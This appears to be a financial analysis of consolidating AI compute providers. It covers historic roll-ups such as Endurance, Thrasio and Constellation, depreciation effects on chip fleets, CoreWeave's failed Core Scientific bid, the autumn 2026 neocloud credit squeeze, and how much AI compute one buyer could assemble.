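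Endurance International Group, based in Massachusetts, bought up web-hosting firms, which store customers' websites on their servers for a monthly fee. It is the closest example in this section to a buyer of small cloud providers. It went public in October 2013, and investors judged it largely by how many subscribers it had. *In the Matter of Constant Contact, Inc. and Endurance International Group Holdings* (2018), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what followed. The companies accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

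In May 2014 senior managers learned that HostGator, one of Endurance's largest brands, had been counting customers who had already cancelled. The first estimate of the overcount was up to 80,000 subscribers. By September a senior manager had seen an estimate of 250,000, but Endurance still reported gains of 93,000 subscribers in the second quarter and 94,000 in the third. In the final analysis, which covered all the company's brands, the overcount was about 424,000, more than a tenth of the total.

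Endurance then corrected the number and changed its definition of a subscriber in the same quarter. The new definition added about 482,000 customers of other products, which more than offset the correction. The company disclosed the new definition but did not reconcile it with the old one. It reported adding about 600,000 subscribers in 2014, 200,000 of them through acquisitions.

Without the overcount of 482,000, the year's increase would have been about 118,000, fewer than Endurance had bought. Some of the overcount probably dated from before 2014, so this doesn't prove that the existing business was shrinking. But with the count wrong, nobody outside the company could have known whether it was.

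In February 2016 Endurance acquired Constant Contact, an email-marketing company that had been inflating its customer count. Constant Contact aimed to add 10,000 customers every quarter. When it fell short, its staff offered a free month to customers who called to cancel, but only to those whose departure would have lowered that quarter's total. The company then counted them as paying customers. It reported 10,000 additions in both the last quarter of 2014 and the first quarter of 2015, but the SEC's revised figure was 5,000 for each. A buyer that relied on the reported numbers would have paid for customer growth at twice the actual rate.

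Endurance paid an $8 million penalty. The SEC also settled with the company's former chief executive, who paid $1.38 million, and its former finance chief, again without admissions (SEC, 2018). The head of the SEC's Boston office said that formal audits often don't cover subscriber figures. The same is probably true of many figures used to judge AI providers, such as contracted megawatts or chips on order.

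Clearlake, a private-equity firm, bought Endurance in February 2021 in a deal valued at about $3.0 billion, according to Newfold Digital's *Clearlake Completes Acquisition of Endurance International Group* (2021). Shareholders received $9.50 a share, compared with a price of $12 when the company listed more than seven years earlier. Endurance did poorly for its public investors without going bankrupt, much like the average company in the study by Brown and his colleagues.

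### Thrasio and the cost of postponed integration

Thrasio, which bought small brands that sell through Amazon's marketplace and ran them together, went bankrupt. Joshua Silberstein and Carlos Cashman founded it in 2018. Its audited revenue rose from $53 million in 2019 to $345 million in 2020, $891 million in 2021 and $1.26 billion in 2022, according to *Appellee's Answering Brief* (Silberstein, 2026), a court filing in a dispute with an investor. Investors valued the company at up to $10 billion in October 2021, about 11 times that year's revenue, according to *Thrasio bankruptcy*, ElevenFlo's AI-assisted summary of the court papers. Thrasio lost $680 million that year.

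By the time it filed for bankruptcy in February 2024, Thrasio had acquired more than 200 brands. The filing listed 24,000 products a year from 350 manufacturers, 376 bank accounts in seven currencies, and about $425 million of excess stock at the end of 2022, according to *A Deep Dive Into Thrasio's Bankruptcy Filing* in Best at Amazon, a newsletter by a former Amazon manager. The brands ranged from children's goods to kitchenware (Digital Commerce 360, *Ecommerce aggregator Thrasio sees a better life after bankruptcy*, 2024), so many of them had little in common beyond being sold on Amazon.

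Thrasio told the court that a surge in online shopping during the pandemic had led it to buy expensive stock and take on warehouses, and that demand then returned to normal. The company had also done little to combine its operations. According to ElevenFlo's summary of the declaration, it held more than 200 warehouse leases at its peak and used over 40 logistics firms, when two or three were usual in the industry. Some of the brands it had bought were unprofitable.

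Scale was supposed to reduce such costs, but the company bought businesses faster than it integrated them. The newsletter reports sales of $97 million for the 13 weeks after the filing. Even allowing for the missing Christmas season, that is a small fraction of the 2022 rate, which suggests that much of the earlier growth depended on continued acquisitions and pandemic demand.

Thrasio's losses explain its failure better than its debt does. It owed $855 million, and its investors had put in about $2.3 billion of preferred stock, so debt was a little over a quarter of the combined total. Its losses in 2021 and 2022 alone were about $1.1 billion, more than it owed. Debt had more effect on who owned the company after the bankruptcy. A bankruptcy valuation put the reorganised business at $470–650 million, less than its loans. The plan that Thrasio (2024) announced removed about $495 million of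 debt, and lenders received shares and new debt in exchange, according to Simpson Thacher (2024), the law firm for one of them. The old shareholders got nothing.

The managers also changed repeatedly. Silberstein left in September 2021, and Cashman stepped down as chief executive a year later. His successor, Greg Greeley, formerly of Amazon and Airbnb, reduced the yearly loss to $419 million, but Thrasio replaced him when it left bankruptcy in June 2024. Most of the brands' founders had left earlier, since Thrasio had bought out more than 250 sellers, giving them what the newsletter calls an "exit". If the findings on founders are right, this is the weak point of the model, because a happy exit for the founder was part of what Thrasio offered.

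What went wrong first at Thrasio is still in dispute. In Cornice Ventures' *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026), two investment vehicles that put $15 million into the company in early 2021 allege that Silberstein gave them false accounts, which showed 2020 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) of about $74 million. Audited accounts, which the investors received only in June 2022, showed a large loss instead. The brief quotes a report by two Thrasio directors, who concluded that Silberstein had chosen "to grow the business rather than focusing on adequate controls".

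Silberstein answers that Thrasio thrived while he was there and that later management squandered its value. He points out that the same directors found the company still had significant value in late 2021, when investors put in more money. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in December 2025 because it was filed too late, and the investors appealed, so no court has decided who is right. In a separate lawsuit, creditors obtained a $65 million settlement with eleven defendants, several of them former managers, according to Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Secures a $65 Million Settlement for the Thrasio Legacy Trust* (2026).

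Even on Silberstein's account, Thrasio bought brands rapidly but did not deliver audited figures for 2020 until 2022. A buyer that does not know what its last fifty acquisitions earn cannot tell whether it is overpaying for the next one. In December 2022 the American Economic Liberties Project chose Thrasio as one of three case studies of the dangers of serial acquisition. Thrasio was bankrupt fourteen months later, so an alarming number of purchases does not prove that the buyer has gained lasting power over a market.

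### A buyer that does not need to sell

Constellation Software has kept buying companies since Mark Leonard founded it in Toronto in 1995. It has acquired hundreds of small firms that write software for particular trades, such as running bus networks. Its method differs from Endurance's and Thrasio's in almost every way that mattered in their troubles. It rarely sells a firm and usually leaves each one with its own name, staff and managers, so it has much less integration to do. It pays for most purchases with cash its firms generate and has hardly issued a new share since it went public in 2006. Senior managers must invest part of their bonuses in its shares. Constellation also separately reports its organic growth, which is usually in the low single digits.

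An owner who intends to keep a firm can earn a return from its profits without multiple arbitrage. A firm bought for five times its annual profit earns 20% of its price each year before tax, as long as profit holds up. Even if profit shrank by 5% every year, the buyer would recover the price within six years. This works only if the buyer refuses to overpay, which becomes harder as the group grows and needs more or larger acquisitions to affect its overall results.

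We cannot tell from one success, chosen with hindsight, which of these habits caused it. Much of Constellation's success may be due to its industry. A bus operator seldom changes its scheduling software, and the firm that sells the software needs little equipment, so it can spend most of its profit on buying other firms. An AI-service provider might resemble such a software firm if its customers stay and its product does not go out of date, but a neocloud does not resemble one at all.

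### Why chip fleets make the sums harder

Private buyers often quote prices as multiples of EBITDA instead of profit. EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. The omission is harmless for a firm whose equipment is desks and laptops, but depreciation may be the largest cost for a firm that rents out chips.

A neocloud that has spent $100 million on chips and servers might collect $40 million a year in rent and spend $15 million on electricity, buildings and staff, leaving EBITDA of $25 million. If the hardware lasts five years, it loses $20 million of its value each year, so profit before interest is only $5 million. A buyer who pays five times EBITDA, or $125 million, is therefore paying 25 times profit, even though the deal looks like the one in the first example. If the buyer borrows 60% of the price at 10%, interest is $7.5 million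 a year, which is less than a third of EBITDA but more than the entire profit.

The same neocloud's profit also depends on a guess about how long its chips stay useful. It would make $8.3 million if it wrote them off over six years and nothing if it wrote them off over four. In 2025 CoreWeave was writing off its servers over six years and Nebius over four, so part of the difference between their reported profits came from accounting policy. A buyer of several neoclouds can raise the group's reported profit by applying the longest write-off period among them to every fleet.

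Delay also hurts a neocloud roll-up because its hardware loses value quickly. A buyer may need three years to assemble ten neoclouds before it can offer the group to investors. By then, hardware that was new at the start and is depreciated over five years has lost 60% of its accounting value, and the group must spend heavily on replacements just to keep its revenue. Dental practices and funeral homes do not lose value this way while a buyer acquires more of them. A neocloud's power connections, building leases and customer contracts may keep their value, so a careful buyer would price them separately from the chips.

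Chips can also lose value more slowly than owners assume in their accounts. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so owners whose older chips were still fully rented earned more from them than planned. Fully depreciated hardware that still earns rent is a bargain for whoever buys the firm. But treating such a year as normal is risky. A buyer who borrows to buy a fleet valued at 2026 rental prices needs those prices to hold until the loan is repaid, and each new generation of chips gives customers a reason to leave the old one.

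## Who is buying AI compute and service firms, and why?

Few buyers in 2025 and 2026 wanted another company's chips. Venture-capital firms, which normally take minority stakes in start-ups, acquired accounting, IT-support and legal-services firms to rebuild them around AI. Neoclouds mostly acquired software makers, though CoreWeave also tried to buy one of its data-centre landlords, whose shareholders rejected the deal. Many neoclouds have struggled to borrow since October 2026, so more of them may soon be available to buyers with cash.

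### Venture capitalists and small service firms

General Catalyst, a venture-capital firm that manages about $40 billion, has set aside $1.5 billion to build companies that buy service firms. Marc Bhargava, who runs the programme, described the method in Sourcery's interview *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*. His team examined 70 kinds of service business and chose the ten in which AI could take over the most work soonest. General Catalyst helps found a company that writes automation software, and once the software works, that company buys service firms and gains their customers. Each venture seems to receive $100–150 million, so the $1.5 billion would fund 10 to 15 of them.

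Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm* found at least ten VC-backed roll-ups at the end of 2025, including Eudia in legal services, Titan in IT support and Long Lake, which manages homeowners' associations.

Thrive Holdings, an offshoot of Joshua Kushner's venture firm Thrive Capital, has more than $1 billion for the same purpose. Bloomberg Law's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026) describes Thrive's investment in Shield Technology Partners, which it helped create in 2025. Shield acquires stakes in small and medium-sized IT firms and uses AI to speed up routine work such as resolving support tickets. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Crete, an accounting group that Thrive backs, had bought more than 20 firms since 2023.

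Thrive Holdings also has a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers work with Thrive's engineers to build customised models for the acquired firms, and in return the researchers learn how ordinary businesses use AI.

Other investors have followed. Lightspeed has taken majority stakes in start-ups that then buy small firms in engineering services and healthcare. The founders of Sequence Holdings, which 8VC backs, plan to buy firms in unrelated industries that share only their potential for automation. The Information reported that Chris Young, who led Microsoft's acquisitions team for five years, was planning a private-equity fund to buy companies, combine them and automate their work.

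Buying small firms lets these investors keep whatever automation software saves, whereas selling the software would earn them only a fee and require persuading each owner separately. The purchase also brings customers, whom a new software company would have to win one at a time.

### Does automation raise profits?

Bhargava said that General Catalyst's companies had begun to double their EBITDA margins (EBITDA as a share of sales) within 12 months, and that AI could free staff from 30–50% of repetitive tasks. A simple example suggests that doubling the margin is possible. Suppose an IT-support firm has sales of $10 million, wages of $6 million and EBITDA of $1 million. If half of its staff's work is repetitive and software takes over 40% of that half, the firm saves a fifth of its staff time, worth $1.2 million. EBITDA rises to $2.2 million before the cost of the software, and the margin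 more than doubles because it was low to begin with.

The firm gets that money only if it employs fewer people or finds more customers for the same staff. Even then, it may lose some or all of the gain to customers. If rivals adopt similar software and customers negotiate a 12% price cut, the whole $1.2 million goes to them.

Bhargava also said that some of the companies had reached $100 million of EBITDA in less than two years. That figure is weaker evidence, because it presumably includes the earnings of the firms they bought. A company that spent $500 million buying firms at five times EBITDA would report the same $100 million without automating anything.

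The companies are private and do not have to publish audited accounts, so these results come from an investor that benefits if the strategy looks successful. At the end of 2025, Newcomer judged that it was too early to assess them. Several investors had told it that Crete and Long Lake were doing well, but it had no details.

It is also unclear how much time AI saves in ordinary office work. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 US employees by BetterUp Labs and Stanford University, 40% said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked polished but lacked substance. They spent nearly two hours on average dealing with each case. Models have improved much since then, so the figure is probably out of date, but an accounting firm is still liable for its mistakes and has to pay someone to check the work.

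Even if automation works, the returns may disappoint venture investors. Newcomer raised the possibility that they would earn two or three times their money, which is typical of private equity, whereas venture capitalists usually aim for ten times or more.

Established IT companies are buying service firms too. Softcat, a large British IT supplier, agreed in September 2026 to buy GDT of Dallas, valuing GDT at $1.05 billion including debt. GDT sells AI equipment and related services to about 20 neoclouds, as Martin (2026) reported in *Before Sale to Softcat, GDT Tapped Into Nvidia-Fueled Neocloud Gold Rush*. Softcat gains a US business and a share of neocloud spending without owning any chips, but it will lose sales if those customers run out of money.

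### Neoclouds have mostly bought software

The table lists the main purchases. ABI Research's *The State of Neocloud* (2025) is the source for the 2025 deals. *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack* (Dina, 2026) and *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* (Palazzolo) are the sources for the other two.

| Buyer | Acquired firm | Year | What the buyer gained |
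|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Weights & Biases | 2025 | Tools for tracking models and experiments |
| CoreWeave | OpenPipe | 2025 | Software for training AI agents |
| CoreWeave | Monolith AI | 2025 | AI for industrial design and testing |
| Scaleway | Saagie | 2025 | Software for managing data |
| Together AI | Refuel.ai | 2025 | Software for preparing data |
| Nscale | Anyscale | 2026 | Ray, which spreads AI programs across many machines |
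| Prime Intellect | A start-up | 2026 | Faster inference |

None of these firms was a rival with a large chip fleet. ABI Research attributes the pattern to competition, arguing that most neoclouds cannot develop such software themselves and that, without it, little distinguishes them from other companies that rent out Nvidia chips. Software also helps a neocloud find its own customers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, which left CoreWeave exposed to one buyer's decisions. Developers who already used Weights & Biases were potential customers for CoreWeave's chips.

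Nscale's deal to buy Anyscale shows how differently software firms and compute fleets are priced. The reported price of $1.65 billion is about $8 million for each of Anyscale's roughly 200 staff. Anyscale's Ray is open-source and free to use, so Nscale is paying for the people, the software and its many users.

However, better software does not always earn a neocloud more money. When a neocloud rents whole machines to Anthropic at a fixed price, Anthropic benefits if they run more efficiently. The neocloud benefits when it sells a finished service, such as answers from a model, because better software lets it serve more customers with the same chips. Many neoclouds are trying to move into that business at once. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) quotes Will Sommer, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that all of them "want to be the full-stack" but "can't all be."

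A rival's GPU fleet is a less attractive purchase because it loses value quickly. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* estimates that the hourly price of renting a GPU could fall by half or more over five years. It also finds that a neocloud's returns flatline if customers use less than 80% of its capacity. A neocloud that buys a half-empty fleet therefore needs to find customers quickly, and it has less time to recover the cost than if it had bought new chips.

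### Why CoreWeave failed to buy Core Scientific

Core Scientific was a bitcoin miner that had converted much of its capacity into data centres for AI, and CoreWeave was its main AI tenant. In June 2024 Core Scientific turned down CoreWeave's offer of $5.75 a share in cash. In July 2025 CoreWeave offered 0.1235 of its own shares for each Core Scientific share, then worth $20.40 a share, or about $9 billion in total. CoreWeave wanted control of about 1.3 gigawatts of power and expected to save more than $10 billion in future rent.

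CoreWeave's bid for Core Scientific failed because of the price. CoreWeave offered a fixed number of its own shares, with no protection for Core Scientific's shareholders if those shares fell. By the vote on 30 October 2025, they had fallen, and the offer was worth about $17 a share, while Core Scientific's shares traded at around $20. Two Seas Capital, a large shareholder, had campaigned against the deal, arguing that it undervalued a company with electrical capacity to rent to AI firms. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, also recommended rejection. CoreWeave refused to raise its offer, and too few shareholders approved it.

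CoreWeave's later share price made the rejection look wise. The shares closed at $42.57 on 25 November 2026, according to AktienCheck's *CoreWeave Aktie* (2026). At that price, 0.1235 of a share was worth $5.26, less than the 2024 cash offer. The comparison is rough because the merged company would have had lower rent and more assets. Still, it gives owners of other data centres a reason to ask for cash, which few neoclouds can spare.

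After the purchase failed, CoreWeave could still use the buildings under its leases, but it would not save on rent or decide what happens to the sites when the leases end.

### Landlords and investment funds

Data-centre landlords attract buyers who want income from AI without the risk of owning chips that become obsolete. In October 2025 an investor group that included BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Aligned had more than 5 gigawatts of existing and planned capacity, so the price was about $8 million per megawatt. CoreWeave's offer for Core Scientific was worth about $7 million per megawatt when it was made. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Aligned's includes debt and planned sites, but neither buyer was paying mainly for AI chips.

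Landlords also make acquisitions. Shih (2026), in *WSS*, described three by Digital Realty, a large US data-centre owner, in a single week of July 2026. It raised its stake in the South African operator Teraco, bought land in Kansas City for a large new data centre, and acquired Columbia Capital, an investment firm that should help it raise money from private investors to pay for construction. Only the Teraco deal added working data centres to its holdings.

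### The squeeze of autumn 2026

Neoclouds must pay for a site and its equipment long before customers pay them. According to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026), CoreWeave had $46.8 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, or about $66 billion including leases. It had owed roughly $21 billion nine months earlier. Its net interest cost in the third quarter was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million.

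In April and June 2026, CoreWeave sold bonds that paid just under 10% a year. By mid-October, worried investors would buy them only at a large discount. A bond that pays $9.63 a year and returns $100 in 2032 yields about 15% if bought for $78, including the $22 gain at the end. Companies whose bonds trade at such yields can seldom afford to borrow more this way.

On 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Extend Slide Overnight* attributes the fall to a bleak Gartner forecast and high inflation figures. Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that the market was behaving "irrationally".

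Companies trying to raise money by selling shares also ran into trouble. The Australian neocloud Firmus abandoned its IPO, and the South Korean neocloud Elice lost more than 30% of its value after its debut, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech's Big Plans*. Nscale wanted a $30 billion valuation, but a group of investors suggested $16–19 billion, Asianet Newsable reported, citing Bloomberg. Analysts at GlobalData expect consolidation to speed up if the planned IPOs of Nscale and Lambda fail, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (2026).

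Neocloud shares recovered on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after announcing his resignation. Nvidia helps finance several neoclouds, so investors took his return as a sign that this support would continue. CoreWeave rose 22%, Nebius 20% and IREN 24%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*.

The recovery ended the next day, when CoreWeave's shares fell almost 12%, and by 4 December some of its bonds yielded nearly 18%. That day investors were reacting to a report that OpenAI, one of CoreWeave's largest customers, was earning about 20% less than it had planned. newmoney's *Sell-off στο AI cloud* reported that a fund that invests in neoclouds had lost about half its value since the start of the year.

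Lenders are still willing to finance some of CoreWeave's borrowing. In the same week, it found strong demand for a $4.35 billion loan at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, according to AktienCheck's *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. The chips that serve a contract with Meta secure the loan. Investors were willing to rely on Meta's payments and those chips, but wanted several times as much interest above the benchmark to rely on CoreWeave as a whole.

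### How many neoclouds will remain?

Gartner (2026) warned on 14 October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be written down by the end of 2030. It calculated that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by then to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but it expects AI to bring in no more than $3.6 trillion that could pay for those data centres. Hyperscalers, unlike neoclouds, can use income from their other businesses to cover losses for years.

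Gartner forecasts that pressure on costs and the lack of a distinctive business will force over 80% of neoclouds to "cease independent operations" by 2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), which closely follows the text of Gartner's announcement. Asianet Newsable instead wrote that 80% of neoclouds would not survive, and RTTNews (2026) gave the date as 2032. That year comes from a separate estimate that more than $4 trillion of assets could be exposed to write-downs by then.

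Gartner's 80% would include neoclouds that sell themselves at a good price, because they also cease to be independent. According to Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, the financial data company Credit Benchmark put the average chance that a neocloud would default within a year at 4.8%. At that rate, about 18% would default over four years. Unless conditions become much worse than the banks behind that estimate expect, most of the firms Gartner has in mind would probably have to merge or find a buyer.

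Industry executives told The Information that even fewer neoclouds would last, only seven to ten out of hundreds, Asianet Newsable reported.

Neoclouds could fail as forecast even while their market grows. In June, Gartner (2026) predicted that neoclouds would win 20% of a $267 billion market for AI cloud services by 2030. That is about $53 billion a year, enough for ten firms averaging $5 billion each but not for hundreds of firms that each need billions of dollars of equipment. However, IT Brew's *Say goodbye to cloud ‘super vendor’ supremacy* (2026) reports that David Smith, another Gartner analyst, expects customers to use more cloud providers, partly because governments and companies want suppliers outside the US. Local neoclouds with government customers might therefore stay independent when larger ones cannot.

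People in the industry also disagree about whether the world has too much AI compute. Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* reports that John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, said in October that capacity exceeded demand. A month later, Greg Clark of GDT told Kulp that spare capacity was very hard to find. Both could be right, because Lovelock counted the compute that AI companies give away in free products as excess. This matters to a buyer because AI companies might stop giving compute away if they run short of money, and a fleet that looked fully rented might then have few customers.

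### Would anyone want to buy them?

Some investors expect strong companies to buy weaker ones. GlobalData thinks neoclouds without strong financial backing will have to merge or find a buyer. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, predicted that 2027 would be turbulent and that well-funded companies would benefit, according to Asianet Newsable. Mark McDonald of Gartner told Kulp that a failing neocloud's assets would not disappear, but might change hands and "probably be repriced".

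Elon Musk also expects "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. But when someone asked whether he was trying to push their share prices down before a takeover, he replied, "SpaceX is not buying any neoclouds. Pointless." He had just announced that SpaceX had raised $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs. A company that can borrow that much and already builds its own data centres has little need for the neoclouds' ageing chips.

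Musk also competes with neoclouds. SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and Google, and its AI unit had revenue of $7.6 billion in its latest reported quarter, mostly from such rentals. If neoclouds fail, SpaceX could win their customers without buying the companies. A private-equity fund that has never built a data centre could reasonably decide to buy them.

### What a buyer would be paying for

Power connections are probably the most valuable thing that many neoclouds own. Amazon has stored billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses because it lacks the power and buildings to run them, according to The Daily Upside's summary of a Business Insider story. It therefore needs sites with working connections rather than more chips. Buyers still have to check that a connection works. Microsoft pulled out of a data-centre deal with Nscale in the UK after power constraints delayed the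 site, and Nebius was late delivering capacity to Microsoft in New Jersey because of a switch from temporary to permanent power.

A large buyer can get chips more cheaply without acquiring a compute firm. It can order the newest ones from Nvidia, and hyperscalers pay less for servers than neoclouds do. An existing fleet is already running, whereas new chips can take three to six months to install. This advantage matters less if customers have already rented the fleet for years ahead.

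The neoclouds' customer contracts may be worth more than their chips. Anthropic has committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, but Martina Raveni of GlobalData notes that a backlog "is not cash". The neoclouds must first spend tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, on the capacity they have promised. A buyer that can borrow more cheaply could make those contracts more profitable. Cutting the interest rate on $20 billion of debt by 5 percentage points would save $1 billion a year, more than CoreWeave's annualized third-quarter operating income.

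A neocloud's engineers know how to keep thousands of chips working together, a scarce skill. But they can leave after a takeover, and a buyer that wants only the staff can hire them without buying the company.

The buyer must also deal with the neocloud's debts. Bonds like CoreWeave's usually let holders demand slightly more than full repayment, often 101 cents on the dollar, if the company changes hands. CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of bonds due in 2032, which traded at around 75 cents in late 2026. If they carry the usual clause, a buyer could have to pay about $1.26 billion for debt that the market valued at about $940 million. The extra $325 million would go to the bondholders, so the buyer would not benefit from the bonds' low market price.

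This gives a buyer a reason to wait for a default, when it could bid for individual sites or negotiate lower debts. Waiting is risky, though, because lenders may take the chips that secure their loans, customers may move to other suppliers, and another bidder may get the best power connections first.

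## How large a share of AI compute could one buyer assemble?

A buyer who acquired every provider that might conceivably be for sale would own at most about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Customers have already rented much of that capacity for years ahead. The buyer's share would also fall by more than half within a year unless the buyer kept ordering new chips on the scale of the largest hyperscalers. A far smaller purchase could dominate AI compute in a single country or among neoclouds.

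### The ceiling

The illustrative calculation below uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and excludes the owners least likely to sell. Nobody could afford the hyperscalers, which hold 71% of total AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. A foreign buyer could hardly acquire Chinese companies' chips without Beijing's consent, and SpaceX is adding chips.

| What remains | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
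|---|---|---|
| World stock | 20 million | 100% |
| Without the five hyperscalers | 5.8 million | 29% |
| Without Chinese companies | 4.7 million | 24% |
| Without SpaceX | 4.2 million | 21% |
| Neoclouds only, if they own nearly all of "Other" | 4 million | 20% |
| Neoclouds only, if they own half of "Other" | 2.5 million | 12.5% |

The last two rows differ because nobody knows who owns the 3.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's "Other" category. Some of these owners need their chips themselves. Tesla, for example, told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

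Governments might also block some sales. Sovereign AI projects probably hold more than a million H100-equivalents, judging by their share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has said these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. A government that promoted such a project to avoid depending on foreign suppliers has a reason to oppose a foreign takeover.

Smuggling may further lower the maximum share one buyer could assemble. Epoch AI thinks most chips smuggled into China passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so some chips that seem to belong to small providers may already be in China. If Chinese owners actually hold 7–13% of the world's compute, the 24% in the table falls to 16–22%.

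### The same purchases by a newcomer and by Google

How much a set of acquisitions raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) depends heavily on the buyer's existing share. Suppose the index starts at 1,250, close to its value for chip ownership at the end of 2025, and twenty owners with 1% each sell to one buyer. Equal shares keep the arithmetic simple, but real owners vary more in size, and acquiring 20 percentage points would mean buying CoreWeave and nearly everyone in "Other".

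The twenty owners contribute 20 × 1² = 20 points to the index before the sale. A newcomer that buys them all has a 20% share and contributes 20² = 400, so the index rises by 380. If Google buys them, its share goes from 25% to 45% and its contribution from 625 to 2,025. The index then rises by 1,400 − 20 = 1,380.

| Buyer | Share before | Share after | HHI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0% | 20% | about 1,630 |
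| SpaceX | 2.8% | 22.8% | about 1,740 |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | 37.5% | about 2,330 |
| Google | 25% | 45% | about 2,630 |

The newcomer would become the world's second-largest owner of AI compute, ahead of Microsoft, but the index would stay below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. If Google were the buyer, ownership would be about as concentrated as in a market with four equal owners.

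A customer that needs a very large fleet might welcome the newcomer, since none of the twenty firms could have served it alone, but a start-up that needs a few hundred chips would lose twenty possible suppliers and gain one. The index cannot distinguish these effects. Whether any authority would examine the twenty purchases at all depends on merger law.

### The price, and the debts that come with it

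CoreWeave would be the largest single purchase. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) put its market value at about $31.6 billion on 11 November, or $58.41 a share. Two weeks later the shares closed at $42.57, which implies a market value of about $23 billion. The buyer would also take on about $47 billion of debt, bringing the cost to roughly $70 billion before any premium and without adjusting for CoreWeave's leases and cash.

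The shares had peaked at about $138 in May, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). At that price, the same equity would have cost about $75 billion. A buyer who waited for the fall would have saved about $50 billion on the shares, but the lower share price did not reduce the debt.

Even after the fall, buying CoreWeave would not be a cheap way to get chips. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's campus in Abilene has about 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that ratio CoreWeave runs about 1.5 million. A buyer would pay nearly $48,000 for each. Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings, whereas CoreWeave leases many of the buildings it uses. The buyer would also get CoreWeave's customers and the power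 it has reserved for later.

Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, costs more relative to its size. Its 292.9 million shares (Nebius, 2026) traded at around $137 on 12 November (ABC Money, *Nebius Q3 2026 earnings beat forecasts, shares still fall 9%*, 2026), which values the company at about $40 billion. Its revenue in the quarter was $981 million, just over a quarter of CoreWeave's, but it lost only $37.5 million, against CoreWeave's $709 million.

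With Nscale at the $16–19 billion that investors suggested, the three companies would cost more than $125 billion, not counting Nebius's and Nscale's debts. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's total capital spending in 2025 at about $110 billion.

Once a buyer has acquired several neoclouds, the owners of the rest can hold out for a higher price, as Core Scientific's shareholders did. Nvidia owns 9.3% of Nebius, according to Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre y dispara su previsión* (2026), and might not want to sell its stake to a buyer who planned to become one of its few dominant customers.

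Whether the purchases could pay for themselves is disputed. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argues that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2–3% on its invested capital. At that return, a buyer who borrowed at 8% would lose money every year. CoreWeave points to rising margins and expects to become profitable in 2028. It raised prices across its products by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, which increases returns if customers keep paying.

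### Capacity that customers have already bought

CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September. That is more than six years of revenue at the annual rate of $20–21 billion it expects to reach by the end of 2026. Customers have reserved its present chips for less time than that, because much of the money is for data centres that CoreWeave has yet to open. Its contracts with landlords and power suppliers cover more than 4.6 gigawatts, almost three times the capacity it now runs.

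Revenue by customer gives a better idea of how much a new owner could use. CoreWeave's fleet amounted to 4.3% of the world's compute. If the two customers that supplied 65% of its revenue in early 2026 also used 65% of its chips, everyone else shared 1.5% of the world's compute, and Meta and others have contracts for part of that. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in November that the company could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting customers but was holding some back. A new owner would therefore find some chips free.

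Customers increasingly pay before the chips arrive. More than 90% of the contract value that Nebius signed in the third quarter included prepayments, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026), and these covered more than the full cost of the equipment. CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Prepayments reduce how much an acquirer has to borrow, but it then owes the customers computing time and cannot use the chips itself without repaying them.

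Nebius also runs some capacity on hardware that its partners pay for, with Nebius supplying the design and cloud software. A buyer of Nebius might therefore gain that business without gaining the chips.

If a model developer such as OpenAI bought CoreWeave, it would, unlike an outside investor, be acquiring chips it already uses. Its share of AI compute ownership would therefore rise by much more than the compute available to its researchers.

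### Rights that a takeover sets off

A change-of-control clause gives one party to a contract extra rights if the other party gets a new owner. Bondholders can usually demand repayment, and a bank may be able to treat the takeover as a default and demand repayment too. A customer may have a right to approve the new owner or end the contract. The wording differs between contracts, so a buyer of twenty firms would have to read hundreds of agreements to learn which rights its takeovers would trigger.

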